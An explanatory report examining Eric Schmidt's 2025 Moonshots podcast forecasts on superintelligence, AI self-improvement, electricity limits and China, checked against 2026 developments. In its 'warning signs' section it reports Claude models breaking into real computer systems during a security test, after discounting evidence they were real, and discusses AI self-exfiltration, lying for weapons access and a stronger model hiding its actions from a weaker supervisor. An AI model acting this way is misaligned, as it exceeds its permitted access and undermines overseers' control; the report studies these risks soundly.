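# Eric Schmidt on the Moonshots podcast in 2025: superintelligence, self-improving AI, electricity and China

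## What did Schmidt record for Moonshots in 2025, and with whom?

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive and investor who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. In 2025 he appeared in three episodes of *Moonshots*, entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast, totaling a little over two hours. He discussed when he expected artificial intelligence to surpass humanity, how AI might come to improve itself, why electricity would limit it, and how the United States and China might compete over it without war. He attached dates or numbers to many of these claims, which makes them easier to check.

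### Schmidt and his hosts

After his decade as chief executive, Schmidt was executive chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, through 2017, and a technical adviser until 2020, according to *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026). By then he had moved into defence and AI policy. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up. When the commission reported in 2021, he said on the Hoover Institution's podcast *The Pacific Century* that America was not ready to win the coming competition in AI and that China was following closely, so his worries about China on *Moonshots* were at least four years old. His latest book, according to the Broad Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt* (2025), is *Genesis* (2024), which he wrote with Craig Mundie and the late Henry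 Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

Diamandis founded XPRIZE, a nonprofit that offers prize money for solving specific technical problems. For some twenty years he has argued that technology leads to "abundance", meaning that as machines do more of the work, things that are scarce now become cheap enough for everyone. On stage with Schmidt, he gave the examples of driverless cars at a quarter of the cost of owning a car, and of first-rate health care becoming free, much as Google made information free. In many of his questions to Schmidt, he assumes the world is heading this way.

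Schmidt's view of Diamandis's abundance thesis has changed over time. In July 2025 he said that, with enough electricity, AI looked likely to produce the kind of abundance Diamandis had predicted. In October he saw a possible flaw. AI has network effects, meaning that a product improves as more people use it, and these tend to concentrate the gains in a few firms and countries. In March 2026, at Diamandis's Abundance Summit, he called the abundance movement "correct", according to The Singju Post's transcript (2026).

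Co-host Dave Blundin starts and invests in companies, some of them out of MIT. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* dates episode 138 to 20 December 2024, so the show averaged about three episodes every two weeks from then until Schmidt's last appearance of 2025. Adverts for Diamandis's newsletter and for health products interrupt the conversations. The newsletter is promoted as having founders and chief executives among its readers, which gives some idea of the audience the hosts have in mind.

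### The three recordings

| Episode | Released | Recorded | Setting | With Schmidt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 183 | 17 July 2025 | 5 June 2025 | Studio in Santa Monica, California | Diamandis and Blundin | About 85 minutes |
| No. 206 | 7 November 2025 | October 2025 | FII conference, Saudi Arabia | Diamandis and Fei-Fei Li | About 26 minutes |
| No. 207 | 11 November 2025 | Probably before 7 November 2025 | Uncertain | Blundin | About 25 minutes |

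Other evidence supports the June recording date for no. 183. In the episode (Moonshots, 2025), Schmidt mentions a drone challenge at a conference the day before. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described drones flying that same week at the AI+ Expo in Washington, which Schmidt's policy group runs. The hosts released the recording six weeks later, so Schmidt's predictions for what will happen "in the next one year" count from June, not July.

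The show notes for No. 206 list the setting as Imagination in Action, a separate series of AI events. But in his introduction to that episode of Moonshots (2025), Diamandis places the conversation at the Future Investment Initiative (FII), an annual investment conference in Saudi Arabia, and Schmidt says on stage, "here we are in Saudi Arabia". The speakers also make a bet about the next five years and agree to settle it at "FII14". That fits the 2025 conference, which was the ninth, since the eighth took place in October 2024. The third person on stage was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who runs World Labs, a company that builds AI models of three-dimensional space.

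The show notes for no. 207 give 7 November as the recording date. Diamandis released no. 206 the same day, and his introduction to it already describes Blundin's interview as the second half of "Eric Schmidt week". He says enough about the interview's contents that it was probably recorded earlier, though he may have been announcing a conversation still to come.

Schmidt had already appeared on the show in April 2024, when he gave Diamandis a 35-minute interview about government policy and deepfakes (episode 99). Ray Data Co's *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes* (2024) summarises that interview. Schmidt also sat on an FII panel that Diamandis released that November as episode 127, and he returned in March 2026 for episode 241. Episode numbers are the safest way to find these recordings, because the titles on YouTube differ from those in the podcast feed. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots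 EP 207* (2025), for instance, gives the title of Blundin's interview as "Eric Schmidt on AI's Biggest Threats".

Quotations from nos. 183 and 206 need more care than dates, because the available transcripts are machine-generated and mark each change of speaker without naming anyone. They also garble names and terms, turning "Blundin" into "Dave London" and "savants" into "soants". Both episodes open with a trailer of clips out of order. The trailer for no. 206 cuts from Schmidt beginning to define superintelligence to Li describing how much AI already knows, so in the transcript the two clips read as a single definition, which neither speaker gave.

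The trailer for no. 183 is similarly misleading. It follows Schmidt's forecast for superintelligence immediately with the claim that AI will soon generate its own "scaffolding", the framework of steps that guides it through a long task. In the full conversation, the person who makes this claim had visited OpenAI with "Peter" the day before, so it must be Blundin, and he is passing on what the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told him. For no. 207, Ray Data Co supplies a timestamped summary, not Schmidt's own sentences. Anyone who wants his exact words from any of the three should check the recording.

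### What he meant by AGI and superintelligence

Schmidt uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. On the day no. 183 came out, he wrote on LinkedIn that "Superintelligence is intelligence beyond the sum of all humans" (Fortune, 2025), and he used nearly the same words in the episode. In October he loosened this definition slightly, to "intelligence equal to the sum of everyone", or better.

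Others set a lower bar for superintelligence. Fortune also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Li told the audience in Saudi Arabia that she agreed with Schmidt's definition, but then defined superintelligence differently, as AI that is better than any human. She pointed out that some of today's AI already meets that definition, since hardly anyone can translate between dozens of languages.

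Schmidt did not always keep to his own definition either. Near the end of the July episode, Diamandis asked what people should know about the arrival of superintelligence. Schmidt answered that everyone would have a polymath in their pocket, "the sum of Einstein and Leonardo da Vinci". That is the combined intelligence of two people, far short of the sum of humanity in his definition. The pocket polymath could arrive years earlier, but he gave a single date for both.

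His remarks on China and on security depend on the difference between training a model and running it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. For the largest models, this takes a huge data centre and, according to one of the hosts in July, 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations or more. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less equipment. The same host put it at four to eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in a single box.

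So the expensive work produces a file that is easy to copy. A thief can steal the weights, or the developer can publish them. A model with published weights has "open weights", so anyone can download, run and modify it. Schmidt usually calls such models "open source".

Running a model can take a lot of computing, though. Newer systems reason at length before they answer, and Schmidt described asking one for a report on factory automation that took about twelve minutes to produce. He called that an enormous amount of time for a supercomputer, and it is part of why he expects demand for computing to keep growing even after training ends.

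### Work, business and purpose

In the July conversation, Schmidt also said he expects AI to raise total employment over the next decade. He argued that automation starts with the most dangerous and lowest-status work, and that a welder who moves to operating a robot arm earns more while the company grows. He added that falling birth rates will leave countries short of workers anyway. He granted that many people, including junior programmers, would lose their jobs. The weak point in his argument is that he reasons from earlier machines, which could not learn the new jobs they created. He recommended that founders build "learning loops", in which a product improves by learning from its users and so attracts more of them. Because the gains compound, a rival only a few months behind may never catch up. Diamandis worried that people would lose their sense of purpose once AI did everything for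 them. Schmidt did not share this worry. He said that coping with such a complicated world would be a full-time job, and that lawyers would use the new tools to bring more complex lawsuits.

### His stakes in the subject

Schmidt has a financial stake in several of the things he talked about, most clearly electricity. He is chairman and co-founder of Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to offer AI companies land, power and data centres together in West Texas. Bolt intends to start with natural gas and build up to one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It eventually aims to reach ten. "Energy is the main constraint in scaling AI," he told Blum, and said Bolt was created to address it. He had made the same claim about energy on *Moonshots* in July.

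Bolt announced $150 million in capital and a partnership with the landowner Texas Pacific Land on 17 December 2025, as reported in The Real Deal's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt-backed firm teams up with Texas land baron* (2025). That was five weeks after the last of the three episodes. Schmidt did not mention the company in the July episode or on stage in October, and Blum gives no founding date. It is therefore unclear whether he already had the stake when he spoke. He brought up Bolt in March 2026, when Diamandis asked him what was constraining AI. If he held his view about electricity before he invested, the investment suggests that he means what he says. Either way, he now gains when investors and officials share that view.

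In July Schmidt admitted to a "conflict of interest talking about Google because I love it so much", and then praised its cloud business. In October he imagined Google inventing superintelligence and called himself biased. Google is also one of the customers he hopes to win for Bolt. He told the audience in Saudi Arabia that he was an investor in Li's World Labs, just after saying that AI would take longer to master the physical world, the problem her company works on.

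Schmidt has led the rocket maker Relativity Space since March 2025, but his policy work is more relevant to what he said on the show. In a May 2026 talk, published as *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he recalled working with both the Trump and Biden administrations to restrict China's access to advanced chips. When he assesses those restrictions on *Moonshots*, he is therefore judging a policy he worked on himself.

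The hosts were not neutral questioners. Diamandis told the March 2026 audience that at their first lunch, Schmidt asked what the top level of giving was at Diamandis's nonprofit and agreed to give that amount, $2.5 million, before they had discussed anything else. Diamandis also thanked him for years of support for XPRIZE. The November 2025 show notes for *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* on Castbox advertise a new investment fund that Diamandis and Blundin run together and list Blitzy, a software company, under "My companies". In the July episode, one host, Blundin judging from the context, says he is the controlling shareholder of companies with about a thousand employees and has other companies selling AI voice agents.

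Both men benefit if AI advances quickly, and in July they mostly built on Schmidt's points and seldom disputed them. The firmest disagreement came from Li in October, when she rejected the idea that AI would solve the fundamental problems of science within five years.

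## How soon did he expect superintelligence, and how would AI get there?

Schmidt made his most specific forecasts in the Moonshots episode he recorded on 5 June 2025, and the deadlines below count from that date. He expected AI to master mathematics first, then programming, then every other field, and thought these specialist AIs might eventually combine into something smarter than all of humanity.

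| Forecast | Time allowed | Falls due | How he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-class AI mathematicians | One year | June 2026 | "likely in my opinion" |
| World-class AI programmers | One or two years | June 2026 to June 2027 | Part of the same sentence |
| Specialised AI "savants" in every field | Five years | June 2030 | "pretty much in the bag" |
| Superintelligence | Within ten years | June 2035 | A bare figure, with no reasons |

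He sounded surer about the savants than about the mathematicians, even though he expected the mathematicians four years earlier. He was more careful in the LinkedIn post that Fortune quoted, where he called the savants only "reasonable to predict".

### The San Francisco consensus

Many AI developers expected all this sooner. Schmidt calls their view the San Francisco consensus, because almost everyone he knows there holds it. In June one of the hosts cited a forecast by "Leopold" (evidently the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner) that an intelligence explosion would happen around 2026 or 2027. Schmidt replied that the dates were "probably off by one and a half or two times", which he considered pretty close.

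The end of 2027 was then about two and a half years away. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 3.75 years, or early 2029, and multiplying it by two gives five years, or mid-2030. Mid-2030 is also his deadline for the savants and is five years before his outer limit for superintelligence. He was probably correcting his date for when AI research takes off, with superintelligence to follow later. Just after forecasting the savants, he said the "real question" was whether they would unify into something superhuman.

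He gave a similar ratio in a talk at the RAISE Summit. The organiser's summary, *Eric Schmidt*, puts the consensus at about three years and his own estimate at about six.

On stage with Fei-Fei Li in October 2025, Schmidt said the consensus was three to four years, meaning late 2028 to late 2029, and that he expected it to take longer. By March 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript, the consensus was two to three years, or spring 2028 to spring 2029. The second range is roughly half a year earlier than the first, so the believers had, if anything, brought their date forward. Schmidt gave no new figure of his own in March. Diamandis summed up Schmidt's position as two years, five years or "someplace in this next decade", and Schmidt did not dispute this.

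In his account of the explosion, a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on AI agents that also do research. The agents need no pay or housing, so only electricity limits their number, and he suggested there might be a million. AI developers have tests that show whether a model has improved, so the agents can find out which of their ideas work. They then use the improved models to look for further improvements, and progress keeps accelerating.

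A million agents might still achieve much less than you would expect from their number. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and many need a lot of computing power. Agents built from the same model may tend to have the same ideas. The argument also depends on the tests measuring progress well, which is easier to arrange for a board game than for general intelligence.

### Why mathematics and programming come first

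Schmidt's case for mathematics and code starts from the fact that language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Mathematics and programming languages use far fewer words and symbols than ordinary language, so he considers them simpler to predict. A computer can also check the result, by verifying a proof or running a program against tests. A model can therefore make many attempts, keep the ones that pass, and learn from them.

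None of this needs new measurements from the physical world. Schmidt calls such work "scale-free," meaning that developers only have to do more of the same, using more electricity, to make more progress. In October he put cyberattacks in the same category.

The small vocabulary probably matters less than he suggests. A line of 50 symbols, each chosen from a set of 100, can be written in 10<sup>100</sup> ways, too many for any computer to search. Being able to check the result matters more, because it lets a model learn which kinds of attempt succeed. In March 2026 Schmidt gave an example from a start-up he is involved with. A programmer there writes a description of what he wants and a test for judging the result, then starts the AI at seven in the evening. It finishes at about four in the morning, while he is asleep. Schmidt said the same work would once have taken him six months and ten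 programmers at Google.

He expects gains in mathematics and code to speed up physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, which all depend on both. Where physicists lack data, he thinks they can generate some of it artificially. He funds groups whose models approximate calculations that would take impossibly long to do exactly. But he accepts that progress will be slower wherever AI has to deal with the physical world.

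### Did the mathematicians and programmers arrive on time?

The mathematics forecast came true only weeks before its deadline. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considered it a real conceptual advance. He said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching through the possibilities, though it also relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Most mathematicians would be proud of such a result. But it is one result, and someone who expected a world-class mathematician to produce a body of work could fairly say that Schmidt's forecast was a few months early.

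The more famous results came after his deadline. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

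These results came too late to count towards the forecast, but they support the reasoning behind it. Having thousands of agents work on a problem whose answer a computer can check is very close to what Schmidt meant by "scale-free".

Schmidt's forecast for the arrival of AI programmers runs until June 2027, and for some kinds of work they are already here. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's model Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. This fits Schmidt's remark in June 2025 that junior programmers would lose their jobs first, while senior ones stayed on to supervise the machines.

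A conversion is a favourable case, though, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Deciding what to build is a different skill, and Sumner's project provides little evidence about it.

### The missing breakthrough

By Schmidt's definition, a savant in every field would still fall short of superintelligence. In June he said that many of the greatest discoveries came from experts in one field who looked at a different problem and saw that a pattern they already knew applied there. He said the models of 2025 could not do this, and that researchers would not know for years whether models could learn to.

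He called the obstacle "non-stationarity of objectives". Developers train a model towards a fixed goal, such as winning a game or answering a question correctly. Someone making a discovery often has to change the goal partway through, because the original question turns out to be the wrong one. (In machine learning, "non-stationarity" more often describes an environment that changes over time. Schmidt applies it to the goals themselves.)

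In October, his test case was whether a computer that held everything people knew in 1902 could work out relativity, which Einstein began publishing three years later. "The answer today is no," he said. One reason he gave is that mathematicians can build each proof on the last, while AI systems struggle to feed new results back into themselves. Developers could instead try enormous numbers of combinations by brute force, but he called the cost of that "insane". He concluded that superintelligence would probably need "another algorithmic breakthrough". That makes his ten-year forecast less firm than it sounds, because nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come.

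Li was more doubtful. She said she did not know whether AI could ever be a Newton, an Einstein or a Picasso. She argued that no AI algorithm could deduce Newton's laws of motion, even if it had all of today's data on the movements of the stars. She thought this required a combination of creativity and abstraction that she did not see in today's AI or tomorrow's.

Diamandis suggested that within five years AI might be in a position to "solve everything". Schmidt thought this likely, although the reasons he gave covered only mathematics and software. Li disagreed that AI would solve all the fundamental problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry in that time. She and Diamandis agreed to bet on it and settle at FII14, which should take place in 2030.

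They named no stake and no way of deciding the winner, and the wording favours Li. She thinks people will keep coming up with new questions, so there will always be unsolved problems to point to. The mathematical results of 2026 have made her position on mathematics harder to defend, but they do not settle the question for physics or chemistry, where a theory also has to match experiments.

### Models that know only the past

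During 2026 several groups began building models that could in principle take Schmidt's relativity test. They train a model only on texts from before a certain date, then test whether it can make later discoveries. In February Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a 1911 cutoff to see whether a model could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. One of the *Moonshots* hosts had already attributed a similar test to Hassabis in June 2025.

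The closest attempt came from the independent researcher Michael Hla. According to 张, Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it some of the clues that Einstein had, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

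A sister model, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff close to the one Schmidt suggested. Its training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. The model is tiny by current standards, with 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. If a model this small fails to discover relativity, that is weak evidence about what a leading model could do with the same books.

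Bigger models of this kind are hard to build, partly because old text is limited and partly because later knowledge leaks in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Despite filtering, the model still contained information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Such a model might appear to discover something that was in its training data. It could not be used for the relativity test anyway, because relativity was well known by 1930.

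Levine and his co-authors tried a different test of originality. They showed the model a few examples of computer programs, which no text from its period contained, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it took a function that encodes a message and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers expect to be able to build a model from old texts that is about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would allow a fairer test but would still be years behind the best models.

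*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several of these models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. All of them did worse on the later text and needed between 19 and 42 per cent more bits to encode it. Llama 3.1, a modern model, also needed 42 per cent more for text from after its 2023 cutoff. So the measure shows how unfamiliar later developments are to a model, but not whether the model could have invented any of them.

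Mullainathan and his colleagues tested something closer to Li's example. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws and looked for a law of gravity in what it had learned. They found a different law for each system, all of them wrong. 张 dates the study to July 2026, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* covered it in 2025, so it probably came out before Li spoke. The study supports her doubts about models that learn by prediction, but not her broader claim about "any" algorithm.

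In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind also makes a theoretical argument that supports her view. He argues that language models are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but lack abduction (proposing a new explanation). Einstein had very little data pointing to general relativity, so pattern-finding cannot explain how he arrived at it. Zahavy suggests that models may need a realistic simulation of the physical world to reason from, and Li's company is trying to build something similar.

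The mathematical proofs of 2026 show how far AI can get without the kind of leap Zahavy describes. They do not refute him, because a proof starts from axioms that people have already accepted.

### Has AI begun to improve itself?

In June 2025 Schmidt said of recursive self-improvement that "we've already crossed that", referring to systems that keep learning as they run, "within limited functions". In March 2026 he said "it's not happening yet", but he was using the term for a system that could follow the instruction to start, learn everything, discover things and report back. He had spent the previous week reviewing research on the subject, and said that scientists did not agree on how to achieve it. Laboratory tests had shown it working only in limited cases that he described as "kind of demos".

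Blundin's prediction about "scaffolding" falls between the two and should not count for or against Schmidt. Blundin said that a model would not discover relativity unaided but could get much further if people laid out the steps. He expected models to lay out the steps themselves during 2025, but he did not consider that complete self-improvement.

By late 2026 AI was doing more of the work of AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks in which it chose the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *AI 2027* scenario Schmidt had read by June 2025, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Every author now expects AI that can replace the best human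 AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, Schmidt was wrong to expect later dates than people in San Francisco did.

Epoch AI, a research group, got a less impressive result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met its standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

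In *TasteVal* the model could see from each experiment whether it was getting closer to a result, while Epoch's staff judged finished work by hand. By Schmidt's own argument, AI should do better on the first kind of task, and the full form of self-improvement may arrive later than *TasteVal* implies because there is no automatic test for choosing what to research. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, but people there still set the direction of the research.

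His forecast of savants in every field by 2030 therefore looks strongest in fields where computers can check the answers, and is still unproven in others. It is too early to judge his forecast of superintelligence by 2035.

### The warning signs

Schmidt used to treat self-improvement as a point at which AI would become dangerous. In an earlier talk at Harvard, part of which Nikola posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that people were safe as long as a system was not "busy learning on its own". If AI systems began talking to one another in their own language and rapidly getting smarter, he said, "we're going to unplug them all". In April 2024 he told Diamandis to watch for three thresholds, according to *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes*: self-improvement, agents inventing their own languages, and AI doing advanced mathematics without human help.

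Fourteen months later he was looking forward to AI mathematicians, and had a different list of warning signs. He would now worry if a system set its own goals and questions, tried to copy itself out of its operators' control, or sought access to weapons and lied to get it. He called these "trip wires", any of which might set off a small disaster that finally made people pay attention. He said the first two had not happened. The change is easy to defend, since proving theorems is not dangerous in itself, but it also shows how people can stop treating a capability as a warning sign once it becomes useful.

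None of the four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) fits the new list exactly. In each, a Claude model broke into real computer systems during a security test. Its instructions said it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. People had set those tasks, and the models were not trying to escape or obtain weapons.

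In his Harvard talk, Schmidt came closer to describing what went wrong. He imagined someone telling a computer to learn everything it could, and the computer then hacking into a hospital to take its electricity. In that example too, a person sets the goal and the harm comes from how the machine pursues it, a danger he left off his 2025 list.

He was fairly optimistic about keeping such systems under control. In June he compared the problem to a professor supervising a student who is cleverer than the professor, and said "it appears that we can" watch what the stronger model does, understand it and so control it, but he named no experiment. The idea is plausible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof. But a supervisor has no comparable way to check a model's intentions, and a cleverer model might hide what it was doing. Anthropic found no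 attempt at concealment in its four cases, so those cases provide no evidence on whether a weaker model could catch a stronger one trying to deceive it.

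## Was he right that electricity is the limit on AI?

In a Moonshots episode released in July 2025, Diamandis asked Schmidt why he thought AI was "underhyped". Schmidt replied that AI is a learning machine, that everything accelerates when the machine learns faster, and that "the natural limit is electricity". He said the United States needed another 92 gigawatts for AI. He counted each gigawatt as one big nuclear power station and said essentially none were being started. Technology companies had been signing long contracts for nuclear power, and he joked that he was glad they planned to be around for the 20 years the plants would take to build. He expected small modular reactors and fusion to arrive too late as well.

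The *Fortune* article quoted earlier, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025), quotes Schmidt as saying "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips". The transcript marks a change of speaker before "not chips", so one of the hosts may have said those two words. The article also attributes to Schmidt a remark that a host seems to have made, that America had built only two nuclear plants in 30 years. In the recording, Schmidt introduced the 92 GW figure with the words "in my recent testimony", the only clue to its source, but the article omits them.

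### Where the 92 gigawatts came from

Schmidt had testified to Congress on 9 April 2025, in a hearing officially recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He said in his opening statement that the most likely estimate was that data centres would need an additional 29 GW by 2027 "and 67 more gigawatts by 2030". That is 96 GW in total by 2030, or 67 GW if he meant the second figure to include the first. He did not say whose estimate it was. The *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) gives no national total, only the size of the largest planned data centres, up to 10 GW each.

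Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) quotes him at the same hearing as saying 90 GW within three to five years. He used 90 again at the TED conference two days later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada has answer to energy needs in AI race, ex-Google CEO says* (2025). The 92 figure looks like a more exact version of a number he often rounded, but its origin is unclear. A 2025 report by the think tank CSIS, which the committee added to its record, forecast that American AI data centres would grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030, a rise of 80 GW. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that AI will require 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030. His figure is in line with both estimates, though neither gives 92 GW exactly.

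He also changed what he meant by 92 GW. In 2025 it was the power that data centres would need. In March 2026, according to The Singju Post, he called it a "shortage" between then and 2030. A shortage should be smaller than the need, because it excludes what companies will supply by building power plants in the meantime. He changed the reactor size too. At 1 GW each, 92 GW is 92 reactors, but in March he used 1.5 GW and got about 60.

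### Capacity and energy

A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast electricity flows, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures how much flows over time. Over all 8,760 hours of a year, 92 GW would supply about 806 TWh. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7 per cent of the country's total of roughly 4,100 TWh. On this reading, Schmidt expected data centres to need extra electricity equal to about a fifth of what the country used in 2024.

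He probably meant something smaller. Data centre operators request grid connections with much more capacity than they use on average, because they need a margin for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate average use at around half of the connection's capacity, though they warn that the evidence is thin. At that rate, 92 GW of connections would carry about 403 TWh a year.

Another of his numbers fits this reading better. In March 2026 he said data centres would use 10 per cent of American electricity. The Berkeley figures imply total consumption of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, so his 10 per cent would be 550 TWh. That is 358 TWh more than data centres used in 2024, and the increase is less than half of what 92 GW could supply running nonstop.

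### What forecasters expect

To estimate future demand, Smith and colleagues count the servers and AI chips that analysts expect manufacturers to ship, multiply by the power each one draws, and add cooling and other overheads. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh. The rise since 2024 equals 52 GW running constantly, or about 104 GW of grid connections. Schmidt's figure was slightly low if he meant connections, but if he meant constant supply, it was too high even for their most extreme scenario, which works out at an extra 74 GW.

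The Berkeley study cites another forecast, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), and Utility Dive reported one from the US Department of Energy. Newer forecasts come from 451 Research, part of S&P Global, and from *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

| Forecaster | Published | US data centres in 2030 | Change from its previous forecast |
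|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Early 2025 | About 430 TWh | Not given |
| Department of Energy | July 2025 | 50 GW of new peak capacity | Not given |
| S&P Global | April 2026 | 183.2 GW of grid power | Up from 117.1 GW in June 2025 |
| EPRI | 2026 | 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity | Range 60 per cent higher |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) | Earlier report stopped at 2028 |

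Schmidt's figure was high when he first used it. Other forecasts have since risen towards it, and 451 Research now projects a larger rise, of about 119 GW between 2025 and 2030. But forecasters disagree on timing. BloombergNEF expects demand to reach up to 194 GW, but only by 2035, according to *US Data Center Power Demand Could Reach 194GW by 2035* (Oladimeji, 2026).

Some of this growth may never happen. Canary Media reports that utilities are using very high forecasts to justify investment in power plants and grids, and that cancelling a project the size of a city would leave them with much less demand than they had planned for. Forecasts based on chips can also be wrong. The Berkeley researchers' revised figure for 2024 was at the low end of their earlier range, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than the researchers had thought.

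### What was built in 2025 and 2026

Data centres got more power in 2025 than analysts expected. According to S&P Global, the grid power supplied to the country's data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose by 25 per cent, or about 13 GW, to 64.4 GW. A forecast made that June had put it at 58 GW. Schmidt wanted another 92 GW over five years, or about 18 GW a year, so supply grew at about 70 per cent of the pace he wanted.

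Almost none of the new supply was nuclear. Kathy Castor, a Democratic congresswoman arguing for renewables, said in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that solar, batteries and wind made up 92 per cent of the power capacity added in 2025 up to November. Capacity overstates how much electricity they supply, since solar panels produce nothing at night and batteries only store electricity. But her figure shows the weakness in Schmidt's comparison. He counted the need in reactors and then pointed out that nobody is building reactors, which makes it sound as if no new power supply is being built.

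Schmidt had given Congress a more accurate account, saying that the likely path was natural gas plus renewables. EPRI also expects gas to provide most of the additional supply under current policies. Meanwhile, old plants are closing. At the hearing, Congressman Morgan Griffith cited an estimate that 115 GW of plants that can run whenever needed would retire within ten years, while demand would rise by more than 150 GW.

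Schmidt has been right so far about nuclear timing. Microsoft's deal to restart Three Mile Island, a plant that closed in 2019, aims for 2028. Four advanced reactor projects had achieved "zero-power criticality" by 4 July 2026, according to *Opening Statement of Weber*, meaning that they sustained a chain reaction without producing useful power. Many advanced reactors also need a more highly enriched uranium fuel that nobody yet makes enough of. Schmidt told Congress that small reactors were "the right answer" and blamed regulators, saying that even a fast approval took 12 years. He thought fusion would solve the problem in about 15 years.

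### Chips, grid connections or money?

In a July report, London Economics International (2025) argued that chips would run out before electricity did. The consultancy compared the total demand American grid operators were forecasting with the world's supply of AI chips, and concluded that there would not be enough chips to use all that power. The Berkeley researchers also report that a shortage of dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, was holding back the market.

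They forecast that the chips would use 649 TWh, but they assume that every chip shipped to the United States will have power and leave out any shortage on the grid. Their forecast therefore cannot settle whether electricity is the limit on AI.

By March 2026 Schmidt was saying that "everybody's out of hardware, everyone's out of electricity". He still called electricity the real constraint in America, but this is a weaker claim than the one *Fortune* printed. A company can be short of both, and which one delays it may depend on where it wants to build.

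The best evidence for his view is the difficulty of connecting power plants to the grid. Buntz (2025) reported in *Ex-Google CEO details massive AI energy needs at House hearing* that Schmidt said developers had the money and the ability to build plants but could not connect them. He put the average wait for new transmission lines at 18 years. Hundreds of gigawatts of proposed plants, mostly renewables and storage, were waiting for approval. The Berkeley figures imply that data centres will account for only a third of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, so they must also share new supply with other users. The shortage therefore has more to do with permits and transmission lines than with any natural limit, and a government could ease it.

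Schmidt has been less consistent about money than about any other constraint. In July 2025 he called the economics of these data centres "unproven". He said that writing off a $50 billion data centre over three or four years would cost $10 billion or $15 billion a year, and that most companies did not yet have the revenue to cover that. The exact range is $12.5 billion to $16.7 billion, before paying for staff, interest or electricity. His lower figure would be right for equipment that lasts five years, the Berkeley researchers' central assumption for AI servers, though they also cite reports of some wearing out in one to three years.

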